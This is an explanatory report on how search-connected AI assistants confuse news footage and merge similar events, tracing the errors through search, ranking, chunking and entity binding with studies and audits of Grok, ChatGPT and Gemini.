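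Grok could also mistake new footage for old. When users asked about a video of the 2026 Minab school strike, it first identified the footage as a 2014 attack on a school in Peshawar, Pakistan. It cited an NBC report whose pictures looked nothing like the video, then insisted that the two matched. It told other users that the video showed a 2021 school attack in Kabul. Later it told some users that the video was from Minab, where an investigative reporter had independently located the building.

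Dismissing new footage as old is the reverse of mistaking an old Khartoum clip for a new attack. Grok did this when it described the Bondi video as an old viral clip. Old footage often reappears during wars, so suspicion is reasonable, but telling an assistant to distrust viral footage could make it dismiss more genuine videos. A useful test therefore needs both old and new footage.

### Footage errors in the 2026 trial

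Full Fact's 2026 trial covered more subjects and assistants. From February, reporters questioned Grok, ChatGPT and Gemini (2.5 Flash, 2.5 Pro and 3.1 Pro) just before publishing each article and again afterwards to see whether the answers had improved.

Each of the 39 major errors is one entry in a published list, and some entries cover several models. In the largest group, a model accepted AI-generated or edited images as real. In another 11 entries, by a count of the list, a model placed genuine footage or photographs in the wrong event, and at least five of those involved the wrong country.

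| What the footage or photograph showed | What the models said |
|---|---|
| A fire near Glasgow Central Station | Tel Aviv (Grok and ChatGPT); an old video (Gemini 2.5 Pro) |
| A fire in Saudi Arabia in 2022 | Tel Aviv (Grok) |
| A gas explosion in Russia | A large fire in Belfast (Grok and two Gemini models) |
| A Corpus Christi procession in Poland | A protest in Southampton (Gemini 3.1 Pro); a protest by Polish farmers (Gemini 2.5 Pro) |
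| A traffic jam in Armenia | People leaving Crimea (Grok); the Burning Man festival in Nevada (Gemini 2.5 Pro) |

Several of the places the models wrongly gave were already in the news. Tel Aviv, for example, was under Iranian attack when Grok placed the two fires there. The models may have relied on what was newsworthy or on the claim they were asked about, since even a neutrally worded question can suggest a location.

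A specific answer was not necessarily more reliable. ChatGPT wrongly said that the video of the Glasgow fire matched footage of a residential fire on a named street in Tel Aviv, first posted by an Israeli outlet on 26 October 2024. The date, street and outlet made it sound as if ChatGPT had compared the videos.

Published corrections helped in some cases. Every model that had accepted a fake picture of a Ryanair window gave the right answer after Full Fact's article appeared. But six of the 39 errors come from the second round of questions, and five of those repeat an earlier mistake. In DFRLab's airport case, Grok began citing the community note within about a minute of the note's first known appearance. It used the note 67 times to call the video fake, though some later replies still treated the video as real.

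## At which steps does a retrieval-grounded model merge two events?

On Sunday, a user asks an assistant, "How many were hurt in the Oregon warehouse fire?" The answer, three, is in P1. To find it, the assistant has to decide to search, write a query, find matching posts, rank them, cut any long documents into passages, and give the best results to a model that writes the reply. At each step, the assistant can mistakenly include information about the fire in Maine or lose the post about Oregon.

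Researchers have tested most of these steps, but usually one at a time and with search programs and models they run themselves. OpenAI and xAI don't publish how ChatGPT and Grok rank results. The experiments can therefore show that a step is able to cause a merger, but its share of the errors in ChatGPT and Grok can only be inferred.

### Step 1: The assistant doesn't search

A model that answers from memory has no information about an event that happened yesterday. Hours after US forces captured Nicolás Maduro, the Venezuelan president, on 3 January 2026, the magazine Wired asked several assistants about the raid. ChatGPT replied "That didn't happen". Perplexity also denied the capture and said that any sensational claims the user had seen probably came from misinformation.

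Wired called such answers expected behaviour, since the training data for that version of ChatGPT ended in September 2024. *AI Chatbots Can Search the Web—So Why Don't They?* (*Columbia Journalism Review*, 2026), by the Tow Center, disputes this. When the Tow Center put the same question to ChatGPT on 5 January, ChatGPT searched the web and answered correctly. OpenAI is unlikely to have retrained the model in two days, so the Tow Center concluded that ChatGPT searches inconsistently. Assistants don't search for every question because searching takes time and computing power, and the companies don't disclose what triggers a search. Perplexity told Wired that its system had flagged the question as "likely fraud" and used less computing power on it.

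The Tow Center repeated only one question on one assistant, after two more days of news coverage, so the result doesn't show how often assistants skip a search they need.

The Maduro answers were also denials, not mergers. Asked about the Oregon fire, a model without search might deny that it happened, or describe an older warehouse fire in Portland from its training data. The second answer would confuse two events, but probably by substituting one for the other rather than merging them. *Retrieval-Augmented Generation with Conflicting Evidence* (Wang, Prasad and colleagues, 2025) tested three models with questions about names that several people or things share. Without documents, the models gave all the valid answers to between 1.0% and 4.3% of the questions. They tended to answer about only one person.

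### Step 2: The query loses the state or the date

The search program receives only the query, so details the assistant leaves out can't affect the results. Adding "Oregon" to the query removes both Maine posts but also P2. Adding the word "Saturday" returns nothing, since no post contains it, but limiting the search to posts published on Saturday returns only P1 and P2. That limit would also exclude a Sunday update on the Oregon fire.

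Follow-up questions are riskier because the assistant has to work out from the earlier exchange which fire, state and day the user means. If the user asks, "Has the number gone up?" and the assistant searches for "warehouse fire number hurt now", without the state or day, the query would match P4 better than P1.

Some evidence on vague queries comes from AmbigDocs, the test of shared names in which Lee and colleagues found merged answers. They used each ambiguous question as a search query and retrieved five passages from Wikipedia. On average, only 1.2 of the five counted as relevant, although a typical question had almost three valid answers. They also scored models, from 0 to 1, on giving each answer with the right full name. GPT-4 scored 0.47 when given only relevant passages and 0.27 when given the retrieved ones.

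Lee and colleagues didn't repeat the search with the full names, so these numbers reflect both the vague query and the weaknesses of one search program. It is harder to establish whether ChatGPT or Grok drops such details in practice. For instance, the public accounts of Grok's errors about Bondi don't include the queries it wrote.

### Step 3: The search matches the topic instead of the event

Counting shared words shows why two similar fires are hard for a search program to separate. Apart from common words such as "how", "many" and "in", the user's question contains "hurt", "Oregon", "warehouse" and "fire".

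| Post | Fire | Words shared with the question |
|---|---|---|
| P1 | Oregon | Oregon, warehouse, fire |
| P2 | Oregon | warehouse, fire |
| P3 | Maine | warehouse, fire |
| P4 | Maine | hurt, warehouse, fire |

P4 ties with P1 because it happens to use the user's word, "hurt", while P1 uses "injured". Comparing the posts with each other doesn't make them easier to sort. P1 shares four words with P3, which is about the other fire, and only three with P2, which is about the same fire.

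Many search systems use a dense retriever, a program that converts the question and each passage into a list of numbers, then finds the passages whose lists are most similar to the question's. It can match "hurt" with "injured" because the words mean nearly the same thing, which would put P1 ahead of P4. But P3 also contains "injured", so both posts about Maine would still have more in common with the question than P2.

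Fayyaz, Modarressi and colleagues (2025), in *Collapse of Dense Retrievers*, compared the scores that retrievers gave to pairs of documents that differed in one respect. The retrievers gave higher scores to documents that were short, mentioned the subject early or repeatedly, or matched the query's spelling exactly. For the query "When was Seyhun born?", a page that began with "Seyhun" scored higher than the same page with the name written as "Houshang Seyhoun".

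One test combined several retriever preferences in a choice between two documents. One document repeated the name in the question but didn't contain the answer, and the other contained the answer in the middle of unrelated text. For the question of who published the game *Assassin's Creed Unity*, one text repeated the game's title and the other named Ubisoft. Even the best retrievers chose the document with the answer less than 10% of the time. A language model gave worse answers with the misleading documents than with no documents.

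The test shows that a retriever can rank a document with matching names above one that answers the question. It doesn't measure confusion between two subjects, because both documents in each pair mentioned the right one. Posts about breaking news are short and often begin with the place and the type of event, like the documents these retrievers preferred. A post like P4 could therefore rank above a long article that doesn't mention the three people injured in Oregon until its tenth paragraph.

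Retrievers also have trouble with time. *TEMPS* (Hassani, Romero and colleagues, 2026) tested them on TimeQA, a set of questions about facts that change over the years. The candidate passages come from one article and differ mainly in the period they cover. The table shows how often each of four retrievers ranked the right passage in the top five, and how often a small language model, Qwen2.5-7B, gave exactly the right answer from those five. The other columns show the results with an added score for matching dates.

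| Retriever | Right passage in top five | Same, with date score | Exactly right answer | Same, with date score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MPNet | 48% | 69% | 22% | 37% |
| BGE | 55% | 71% | 26% | 37% |
| E5 | 60% | 72% | 29% | 38% |
| Mistral | 65% | 71% | 30% | 38% |

The language model stayed the same, so the better answers came from better retrieval. But on another set of questions, TempReason, the date score made all four retrievers less likely to include the right passages in the top five.

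The score treats each expression of time as a stretch of days with a midpoint m and a variance v, where v is the square of the number of days divided by 12. The mismatch between a first stretch and a second is

D = ½ ln(v₂/v₁) + (v₁ + (m₁ − m₂)²)/(2v₂) − ½

and the score that the program learns to imitate is 1/(1 + D). Comparing Saturday with the same Saturday gives 1. Comparing it with the whole weekend gives 0.59, and comparing it with Sunday gives 0.14. The order matters, because a single day fits inside a weekend but a weekend doesn't fit inside a day. Comparing the weekend with Saturday gives only 0.30.

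This score would favour the Oregon posts if every post named its day and the user asked about Saturday's fire, but the user gave no day and P1 contains no expression of time. The score would also count against a Sunday post that reported a real change in the number of people injured in Oregon.

### Step 4: The ranking favours the other fire

Sorting by date puts the posts in the order P4, P3, P2, P1. If the software keeps the first two, the model receives only posts about Maine. If it keeps the first three, the model also receives P2, which is about the right fire but gives neither the state nor a count. The only number in those three posts is eleven. The model receives the correct answer only if the software keeps all four.

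An assistant that received the first three posts might answer "eleven", but it couldn't say that injuries rose from three, because it never received P1. It could make that error only if the ranking kept P1 and at least one Maine post. Sorting by popularity could do this if P1 had attracted many likes on Saturday and P4 was spreading quickly on Sunday.

A popular event can also crowd out a less popular one entirely. For example, posts about the Paris attacks could crowd out those about the Beirut bombings. Entity linkers are similarly biased towards famous people.

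Uneven coverage causes problems even when posts about both events reach the model. Wang and colleagues tested this with 200 questions that each had two correct answers. One document supported the first answer, and they increased the number supporting the second from one to three. All the documents were accurate and relevant. As the imbalance grew, Llama 3.3 70B became up to 8% less likely to include both answers when given all the documents at once. Wang and colleagues attribute this to the model favouring the better-supported answer and leaving out the other.

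An omission of this kind differs from a merger, but it could be just as misleading to a user who asked about Oregon if the model kept the count from Maine.

The experiment controlled which documents the model received, so it shows that unequal numbers of documents in the input have an effect. It can't show that Grok's "Top" or "Latest" sorting produces unequal numbers. To establish that, someone would need the ranked list of posts behind an answer, including the posts that ranked too low for the model to receive.

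### Step 5: Cutting the text removes the place

Search programs often divide long documents into passages of a few hundred words or less. Suppose a news article begins, "A fire broke out on Sunday at a warehouse in Portland, Maine." Six paragraphs later it continues, "Eleven people went to hospital, and the fire was still burning at noon." If the program stores the later paragraph separately, a reader who sees only that passage can't tell where the fire was.

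This loss also makes the passage harder to find. *Context is Gold to find the Gold Passage* (2025) gives the example "He became emperor in 1804", which a search for Napoleon may miss because his name is in an earlier paragraph. To measure the effect, its researchers used a language model to remove details from paragraphs in football articles when the rest of the article already provided them. As more details disappeared, ordinary retrievers became much worse at finding the right paragraph, but retrievers that took the whole article into account did not show the same decline.

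For the two fires, a stripped passage creates a second problem that these researchers did not test. A search for "warehouse fire injuries" could return the paragraph about eleven people without the sentence about Maine. If the same search also returned P1, "Oregon" might be the only state in the model's input. The model would have no evidence that the eleven people were somewhere else.

Posts are usually short enough to stay whole, but a reply has the same problem if the model receives it without the post it answers. For example, "Now eleven, according to the fire chief" can't be understood without the post about Maine above it.

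Developers have two main ways to restore the missing context. Anthropic's Contextual Retrieval uses a language model to add a short explanation to the start of each passage, such as "This paragraph concerns the fire in Portland, Maine." According to *CRAwLeR* (2026), Anthropic found that this reduced the share of failed searches by 35%, or by 49% when Anthropic also used the explanations for word matching. Late chunking processes the entire document before dividing it into passages, so the numbers representing each passage also reflect the text around it.

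Independent results are mixed. *Does Document Structure Help Dense Retrieval?* (2026) notes that Anthropic's figures come from an internal benchmark and that an outside evaluation found only marginal gains. It also cites a test on questions about Covid-19 in which late chunking lowered a standard ranking score by 21 points on a 100-point scale.

Part of the disagreement comes from the kind of search. *Beyond Chunk-Then-Embed* (2026) found that adding context generally improved searches across a large collection of documents but hurt searches within one document. A plausible reason is that the added context makes passages from the same article more alike. That makes a particular paragraph harder to find, but it could help keep an article about Maine apart from one about Oregon. Added context wouldn't help with P4, because the post has no surrounding article to identify the state.

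### Step 6: The model writes one story

Even after a perfect search, the model must still work out which facts belong together. If it receives only P1 and P4, it may write that injuries rose from three to eleven, an understandable mistake caused mostly by the earlier steps. If it receives all four posts, P3 gives it enough information to avoid the mistake.

AmbigDocs tests this last step directly. Lee and colleagues started with Wikipedia's disambiguation pages, which list the people, places and things that share a name. For each name, they looked for two passages about different subjects that shared a run of four to nine words, so that the passages covered similar topics without being copies. They had a language model write a question that each passage answered differently, then looked for further answers among the remaining subjects. The finished dataset has 36,098 questions about 102,624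 subjects. They checked 100 questions by hand and found a wrong answer in 4% and a passage covering more than one of the subjects in 2%.

They gave five models up to five relevant passages in random order. The table uses the five categories illustrated earlier with the Portland example. A merged answer gives several facts without properly separating the people or things they belong to. The last column shows the share of merged answers after the models received two worked examples.

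| Model | Complete | Partial | Ambiguous | No answer | Merged | Merged, with examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 26.9% | 32.1% | 15.2% | 4.7% | 21.0% | 21.7% |
| Mistral 7B | 32.8% | 41.9% | 4.4% | 2.0% | 18.9% | 18.9% |
| Llama 2 13B | 12.9% | 33.7% | 22.7% | 7.7% | 23.0% | 22.7% |
| GPT-3.5 | 7.0% | 47.4% | 18.9% | 6.5% | 20.2% | 18.6% |
| GPT-4 | 38.9% | 25.0% | 12.0% | 3.1% | 21.0% | 12.8% |

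About a fifth of the answers were mergers, with little difference between models. This happened even though each passage came with the title of its Wikipedia article, which gave the models the information they needed to tell the subjects apart. A model that receives P4 alone doesn't have that information.

One answer closely resembles the Portland error. Asked when "Senator Grundy" served in the US Senate, Llama 2 7B replied that he served from 1929 to 1930 "and again" from 1829 to 1838. These were the terms of two different men, Felix Grundy and Joseph R. Grundy. The passages contained every date, but the model added "and again", which merged the two careers.

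When Lee and colleagues also gave the models one relevant passage at a time, the models recovered between 77% and 86% of the words in the correct answers, compared with 39% to 63% when they had several passages. The models could read each passage well enough, so the difficulty came mainly from handling several at once. However, some of the drop reflects answers that covered only one subject, rather than confusion between subjects.

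The test used deliberately ambiguous questions, whereas the user's question named the state, Oregon. A program also sorted the test's answers into categories by matching words, although it agreed closely with human judgements on 500 answers. For these reasons, the 20% figure can't be used to estimate how often assistants merge news events.

Wang and colleagues later tested newer models on 1,000 AmbigDocs questions. Given all the passages together, Llama 3.3 70B included every valid answer and no wrong one for 54.2% of the questions, GPT-4o-mini for 51.5% and Qwen2.5 72B for 41.2%. The task remained difficult for models released in 2024, but these results don't give a newer rate of merging, because the measure checks only whether the right answers appear, not whether each has the right name beside it. A reply that merged two senators by saying "Senator Grundy" served from 1829 to 1838 and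 from 1929 to 1930 could count as correct.

GPT-4o-mini's score rose from 51.5% to 63.0% when Wang and colleagues had a separate copy of the model read each document, then combined the results over several rounds. This is further evidence that giving the model all the passages together is part of the problem, though the extra rounds may account for some of the improvement.

A model might avoid a merger by noticing that two passages conflict. Lee, Lee and Kim (2025) tested this in *MAGIC*, using 1,080 pairs of similar texts with deliberate contradictions. They told five models to look for conflicts and gave credit only if a model found one in each of three attempts. GPT-4o-mini did so for 84% of the pairs but correctly identified every point of conflict in only 55%. OpenAI's o1, a model designed for longer reasoning, scored 68% and 50%.

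Those models had instructions to look for contradictions, but an assistant answering a question about a fire usually doesn't. The Portland posts would also be harder in one respect, because the injury counts are compatible and the only conflict is between "Oregon" in P1 and "Maine" in P3.

### How models keep facts attached to their subjects

Some researchers have looked inside language models to learn how the models connect a fact to its subject while reading. The researchers call this binding. For the fires, the model has to bind "three" to Oregon and "eleven" to Maine.

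*How do Language Models Bind Entities in Context?* (Feng and Steinhardt, 2023) uses short texts about people and places. In one, Alice lives in the capital of France and Bob in the capital of Thailand, but the text names neither city. The paper found that the model adds a kind of tag, called a binding ID, to its internal representations of these words, with one matching pair for Alice and France and another for Bob and Thailand. When asked where Bob lives, the model uses his tag to find the matching country and answers "Bangkok".

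The strongest evidence comes from an experiment on LLaMA 30B in which Feng and Steinhardt switched the tags of the two countries and left everything else alone. The model then connected Alice with Thailand and Bob with France, and its accuracy on the original text fell from at least 99% to 3% or less. Switching the people's tags as well restored the original pairs and brought accuracy back to at least 97%. Random changes of the same size had almost no effect.

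They also moved the tags closer together. When the two tags were nearly the same, a smaller LLaMA model was right only about half the time, as expected from guessing between two countries.

In Feng and Steinhardt's account, the tags depend on whether a pair comes first, second or third in the text, not on what the pair is about. The experiment therefore doesn't show that two similar fires receive similar tags, or that the model mixes them up for that reason. The researchers made the tags hard to distinguish by moving them. The texts were also very simple, with two or three pairs, and in one question-answering task the model used a different method.

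The number of items may be a better explanation than their similarity. Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger (2025), in *Mixing Mechanisms*, studied lists of up to 20 groups, in the style of "Ann loves ale, Joe loves jam, Pete loves pie". They found that models combine three signals to answer a question such as "What does Joe love?":

- The positional signal indicates where in the list the answer should be, in this case the second group.
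- The lexical signal uses the name in the question, "Joe", to find the word bound to it.
- The reflexive signal points directly to the answer, "jam".

Position was a precise signal at the beginning and end of a list of 20 groups, but imprecise in the middle. There, position alone determined only about 20% of the responses from one small model, Gemma 2 2B, and many of its other responses came from neighbouring groups. The lexical and reflexive signals remained precise and helped compensate. Gur-Arieh and colleagues found a similar pattern in nine models with 2 to 72 billion parameters. A formula that combined all three signals predicted Gemma's responses much better than position alone, with a similarity of 0.95 out of 1 compared with 0.44.

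When the researchers added about 10,000 tokens (words or parts of words) of filler between the groups, the lexical signal weakened, and the positional signal almost disappeared for the first half of the list, except for the first group. A set of search results is also long and full of irrelevant text.

Gur-Arieh and colleagues measured these percentages after copying part of the model's internal state from one text into another so that each of the three signals pointed to a different answer. In normal use the signals usually agree, so the percentages are not error rates.

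Their lists also never repeated a name, whereas the repeated name is the main difficulty in the Portland posts. The word "Oregon" occurs only in P1, so if the user asks about Oregon, the lexical signal should lead to "three". If the user asks about "the Portland fire", the name doesn't distinguish the posts because it occurs in all four. The model would have to rely more on position, which is least precise in the middle of a long list. On this reasoning, a model that receives 20 posts about several fires should be most likely to take a wrong number from a neighbouring post.

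Neither study tested that prediction. A researcher could test it by giving a model the same 20 posts in different orders. If the wrong number usually came from whichever post was next to the right one, blurred position would be a likely cause. If it came from a post about the other Portland regardless of order, the shared name would be a better explanation.

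## How often do search-connected assistants confuse events or people?

Over two weeks in February 2026, Suzgun and colleagues asked six assistants 2,100 questions about same-day news. Of the 12,600 answers, 88.1% were correct. In 67 answers, about one in 190, the main error was attaching a fact to the wrong person, organisation or location. This is the closest figure to a rate of confusion in the main studies of news answers, but it doesn't measure how often assistants conflate events.

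### Two weeks of BBC news

Each day from 9 to 22 February, Suzgun and colleagues collected the top 15 articles from each of six BBC services, which publish in English (for the US and Canada), French, Arabic, Hindi, Russian and Turkish. Google's Gemini 3 Flash then wrote 25 questions per service, each with five possible answers. The questions stated the date and asked for a detail from an article, such as a figure, a quote, a name or a place. The wrong options imitated typical reading errors, such as a number close to the right one or a statement credited to the wrong source.

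All six models answered each day's questions in parallel, with web search turned on. Gemini 3 Flash got 95.6% right, Grok 4 95.0%, Gemini 3 Pro 93.7%, Claude 4.5 Sonnet 90.4% and GPT-5 85.0%. The older, smaller GPT-4o-mini got 69.0%. The gap between the top two means little, partly because Gemini 3 Flash wrote the questions. In an earlier test with weekly news quizzes, the best systems scored about 60% in 2022 and in the low 80s by 2024. The questions are not directly comparable, but these results show that assistants have improved a lot.

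Five-option questions are easier than the open-ended questions people normally ask. On 6 April 2026, the researchers gave the models one day's questions with the options and again without them. Accuracy fell from 86.9% to between 70.2% and 71.1%, depending on which of three language models graded the free answers. The error rate therefore more than doubled, from 13% to about 29%. Grok 4's accuracy fell by 13 points and GPT-4o-mini's by 22.

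Answer options can also lead a confused model to the right answer by accident. Suppose a question about the Oregon warehouse fire offered two, three, five, six and nine as the number of injured people. A model that had merged the two fires and arrived at eleven would not find that number, so it might check again and choose three. Gemini 3 Flash wrote the options from an article about the right event, so a number from a similar event would appear among them only by chance.

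The models could answer many of the questions without that day's news. They got 51% to 61% of the US and Canada questions right with search turned off, and 89% to 97% with it on. Guessing would give 20%. Suzgun and colleagues explain that such questions often concern new developments in stories the models already know. A model would have much less background knowledge about a warehouse fire involving nobody famous.

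Small events were also harder to find. Searches that returned nothing useful were often for a local detail, and in Hindi frequently for an incident in a village. Every model did worst in Hindi, with an average of 79.3%, compared with 88.9% to 91.3% for the other five services. The BBC's top stories are easier to find than a fire that only a few local accounts have posted about, so the results probably overstate the accuracy of an assistant that answers from live posts. The study did not test answers from live posts separately.

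### Eight kinds of wrong answer

Three language models sorted each of the 1,497 wrong answers into one of eight classes. The table uses the researchers' names for the classes and adds each class's share of all 12,600 answers.

| Class | Answers | Share of errors | Share of all answers | What went wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retrieval failure | 581 | 38.8% | 4.6% | The search found little or nothing relevant. |
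| Source divergence | 490 | 32.7% | 3.9% | The model used a related source with different details. |
| Answer formatting | 137 | 9.2% | 1.1% | The model had the right information but gave it in a form the scoring program couldn't read. |
| Inference override | 123 | 8.2% | 1.0% | The model preferred its own reasoning to the evidence. |
| Entity misbinding | 67 | 4.5% | 0.5% | The model attached a fact to the wrong person, organisation or location. |
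| Reading comprehension | 49 | 3.3% | 0.4% | The model misread the right source. |
| Temporal misalignment | 27 | 1.8% | 0.2% | The model confused times or gave outdated information. |
| Qualifier binding | 23 | 1.5% | 0.2% | The model lost a qualifier, such as "proposed". |

The first two classes make up 71.5% of the errors. When a model found the right source, it almost always extracted the right answer. This suggests that many confused answers begin with the search, although the model writes the queries and chooses among the results.

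Source divergence covers very different mistakes. In one case, a BBC Hindi article said that Indians make up 7% of the world's merchant sailors. English-language shipping sources give 10% to 12%, and a model that found one of them answered 10%. The question wasn't about an event, so the model hadn't confused two events. In Russian, however, Suzgun and colleagues often saw models answer from a different story about the same person or subject. Some of these errors may be similar to the Portland one, but the published classes don't separate them from errors like the one about sailors.

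Similar substitutions in Hindi recurred in models from all four companies, so a user who checks one assistant's answer against another's may get the same wrong fact twice.

The smaller classes are uncertain because the three classifiers all agreed on only 54.5% of the errors. In 141 cases each chose a different class, and a fixed order of priority decided which one to use. That is more than twice the number of answers in the misbinding class, so human classifiers could have counted noticeably more or fewer misbindings. The researchers also think 1.8% is too low for confusion about time, since many such mistakes are in the source divergence class. For example, a model might give the date of a vote instead of that of the decree that followed it.

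### Between 0.5% and 4.6%?

The classes suggest that the assistants confused one thing with another in between 0.5% and 4.6% of the 12,600 answers. The lower bound counts only the 67 answers with misbinding. The upper bound adds the 27 answers with confused times and all 490 with a divergent source, for a total of 584.

Neither number is a reliable bound on the rate of event conflation. The true rate could be below 0.5%, because misbinding can happen within a single event. For example, a model that attributes a minister's statement to the prime minister has misbound it, even if both spoke about the same fire.

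The true rate could also be above 4.6%, because how an error is classified depends on which posts the model found. Suppose a model is asked how many people the Oregon fire injured and answers "eleven". If it had found only P4, the error would probably count as source divergence. If it had found all four Portland posts, the same answer would look like misbinding. If it had found almost nothing about Oregon, the classifiers might call the error a retrieval failure, which the 584 answers don't include.

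An answer can contain a merger and still count as correct, because the score depends only on the chosen option. If the question asks when the Oregon fire started, a model can choose the correct option, "Saturday", and then falsely add that injuries later rose to eleven.

The questions weren't selected to include similar events either. One asked for the time and place of a Lamborghini crash in Kanpur, India, and it's unlikely that a similar crash was in the news that week. A test of confusion would need pairs of similar events, such as the two warehouse fires, and the rate of confusion would depend heavily on how similar the events in each pair were.

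Misbinding made up 11.3% of failures among the search agents that Liang and colleagues studied, but they also counted facts attached to the wrong time as misbinding. Combining temporal and misbinding errors in the news study gives 94 errors, or 6.3%, so the broader definition explains only part of the difference between the studies. The search agents also faced harder questions, which may explain some of the rest.

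### When the question contains the mistake

People who ask about the news sometimes have their facts wrong. *Reading Today’s Headlines Through AI* (2026), a summary by two of the researchers published by Stanford University's institute for human-centred AI (HAI), lists conflating events among users' mistakes.

Suzgun and colleagues tested assistants by changing one detail in questions about US and Canadian news. In one example, a BBC article described the nine people who died in an avalanche near Lake Tahoe as a group of friends and their mountain guides. The altered question asked who made up the group of six survivors. One option repeated the article's description of the dead, so a model that matched the words without checking whom they described would choose it. Another question gave a correct percentage but credited it to the wrong organisation.

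Each altered question had six options, including one for insufficient information. Four models answered 100 of them over four days. They scored between 19% and 70%, compared with 88% to 96% on the ordinary questions from those days. Guessing on the altered questions would give about 17%. The researchers also recorded how often each model flagged or corrected the false premise.

| Model | Noticed the false premise | Gave the right final answer |
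|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 | 59% | 70% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 80% | 55% |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 78% | 46% |
| GPT-5 | 36% | 19% |

Detecting a false premise and finding the right answer are partly separate abilities. Claude detected 78 false premises but gave only 46 right answers, so it must have detected the false premise and still answered wrongly at least 32 times. In those cases, it either failed to find the correct information or chose a wrong option despite having detected the problem. Grok answered at least 11 questions correctly without detecting the false premise, since its search often found the true facts anyway.

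These differences matter to someone who has mixed up two events. Suppose a user asks, "Now that eleven people are hurt in the Oregon warehouse fire, what caused it?" An assistant might find the right cause but never mention that the eleven people were in Maine, leaving the user with a correct answer and the same false belief. Another assistant might object to the number but get the cause wrong, which would at least warn the user that something needs checking. That warning does not raise the multiple-choice score. An assistant that accepts the number does the most harm, because its answer appears to confirm the mistake. GPT-5 accepted 64 of the 100 false premises.

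Suzgun and colleagues suggest that models take the user's account as true and then look for material that fits it. A search query that repeats the user's mistake can make this worse. For example, "Oregon warehouse fire eleven injured" shares four of its five words with P1 and four with P3, so a post about Maine matches the query as well as the post about Oregon does.

Users can also include a false premise in a question deliberately, as one apparently did when asking Grok who Edward Crabtree was. These exchanges are public on X, so if a reply accepts a premise that confuses two people or events, users can cite it as evidence in the same thread.

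The results are better evidence of a weakness than of how often it causes errors in normal use. Gemini 3 Flash wrote the altered questions to be misleading, and all of them were in English. With 100 questions per model, small differences such as 80% against 78% are not meaningful. The published examples also move facts between groups or organisations within one story, so a test with two similar events could give different scores.

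### Fact-checks by Grok on X

Studies of Grok's public replies come closer to the conditions of the Bondi case. In *@Grok Is This True?*, Renault, Mosleh and Rand (2026) counted 1,671,841 English-language fact-check requests that X users made to Grok and Perplexity between February and September 2025. These were 7.6% of all interactions with the two bots, and most concerned politics, economics and current events. According to Indicator's *Grok is this true?*, that question was the most common message to Grok in the six months after X built the chatbot into its platform.

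Renault and colleagues then compared the bots' ratings of 100 posts with those of professional fact-checkers. Grok agreed with the fact-checkers 54.5% of the time and Perplexity 57.7%. The fact-checkers agreed with each other only 64.0% of the time, so Grok's 45.5% disagreement rate is not an error rate. The 9.5-point gap between Grok's agreement with the fact-checkers and their agreement with each other is more meaningful.

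Later data may have narrowed that gap. *Fact-check?* (Wack and Warren, 2026) cites a revised version of the study with 188 posts, in which Grok 3 agreed with a fact-checker 57.9% of the time and the fact-checkers agreed with each other 59.3% of the time. Both samples are small. Together they suggest that Grok agreed with fact-checkers either somewhat less often than they agreed with each other or about as often.

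The original study also found that versions of Grok available to developers agreed with fact-checkers more often than the bot on X did. The developer versions' agreement with fact-checkers did not differ significantly from the fact-checkers' agreement with one another. Suzgun and colleagues also used the developer version, so Grok 4's 95.0% on the BBC questions may not apply to Grok's replies on X.

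An assistant and a fact-checker can agree on a verdict even when the assistant has confused two events. If a user asks Grok whether P4 is true, the right verdict is "true", because eleven people were hurt in a Portland warehouse fire. Grok could give that verdict while mistaking the location for Portland, Oregon. A fact-checker who correctly placed the fire in Maine would also rate the post "true", so Grok's answer would count as a success in the study.

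Sources could help a reader notice such a mistake, but Grok often leaves them out. Wack and Warren collected 47,899 requests for verification from January and February 2026 and used a language model to classify Grok's answers. They found that 30.4% named a source or gave a link, 59.8% referred vaguely to reports or searches, and 9.8% gave no evidence.

### Fast replies and slow corrections

On X, Community Notes can correct a false post, but they usually arrive long after Grok's answer. *Asking Grok* (Bobek, Demirel and Pröllochs, 2026) measured the delay using 169,137 exchanges from Grok's first months on the platform. Wack and Warren measured it using their newer sample, which includes only requests for verification.

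| | Bobek and colleagues, March to May 2025 | Wack and Warren, January and February 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Median time for Grok to reply | 2.68 minutes | 59 seconds |
| Posts that received any note | 4.9% | 15.6% |
| Median wait for a visible note | 21 hours after the post | 7.3 hours after the first request to Grok |

A note becomes visible only if contributors who usually disagree rate it as helpful. Of the posts in the 2025 sample that eventually got a visible note, 85.7% had users asking Grok before the note appeared. In the 2026 sample, only 3.3% of the posts had a visible note when the data was collected. Most of the others will never have one. Some don't need one, because the system doesn't display notes that confirm a post is true.

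For many posts, then, Grok's reply may be the only check that appears in the thread. Even when a note does appear, it addresses the original post and may not correct what Grok said about it. If Grok confused the two warehouse fires in a reply to an accurate post about Oregon, the original post would contain no false claim for a note to correct.

The typical reply reaches few people. Bobek and colleagues found a median of 44 views and no likes, replies or reposts. But a reply can affect the people who see it. In an experiment with 1,592 people in the United States, Renault and colleagues found that fact-checks by language models changed how accurately people judged claims, by about as much as professional fact-checks had in other studies.

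Asking another bot on X is a limited safeguard. When Grok and Perplexity rated the same posts, they agreed 52.6% of the time, though they gave directly opposite verdicts only 13.6% of the time.

### Why another study found problems in 45% of answers

The best-known audit of news answers, *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), reports a much higher error rate because it counts more kinds of error. The European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an alliance of public broadcasters, conducted it with the BBC and 21 other broadcasters in 18 countries. In May and June 2025, they put 30 common news questions to the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity. Journalists rated 2,709 answers for accuracy, sourcing, context, separation of fact from opinion, and editorial comment that the assistant had added.

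They found at least one significant issue in 45% of the answers. Sourcing was the most common problem, with significant issues in 31% of answers, including missing links and sources that didn't support the claim. Accuracy was a significant issue in 20%. Gemini had significant issues in 76% of its answers, mostly because of its sourcing, but its accuracy was similar to that of the other three assistants. This study would count an answer with the right facts and a broken source against an assistant, while Suzgun and colleagues would mark it correct.

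The 20% is therefore the more relevant figure for confusion, though it also includes invented facts, altered quotes and outdated information. Some of the examples involve two events or places:

- Asked who had won Portugal's legislative elections, Copilot ignored the vote of May 2025 and described the one in 2024.
- Asked about the name "Gulf of America", ChatGPT explained a change to the name of the Persian Gulf instead of the Gulf of Mexico.

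The first answer substitutes one event for another, and the second confuses two places. Both users' questions were short and left out a detail, such as the year, that would have helped to tell the events or places apart.

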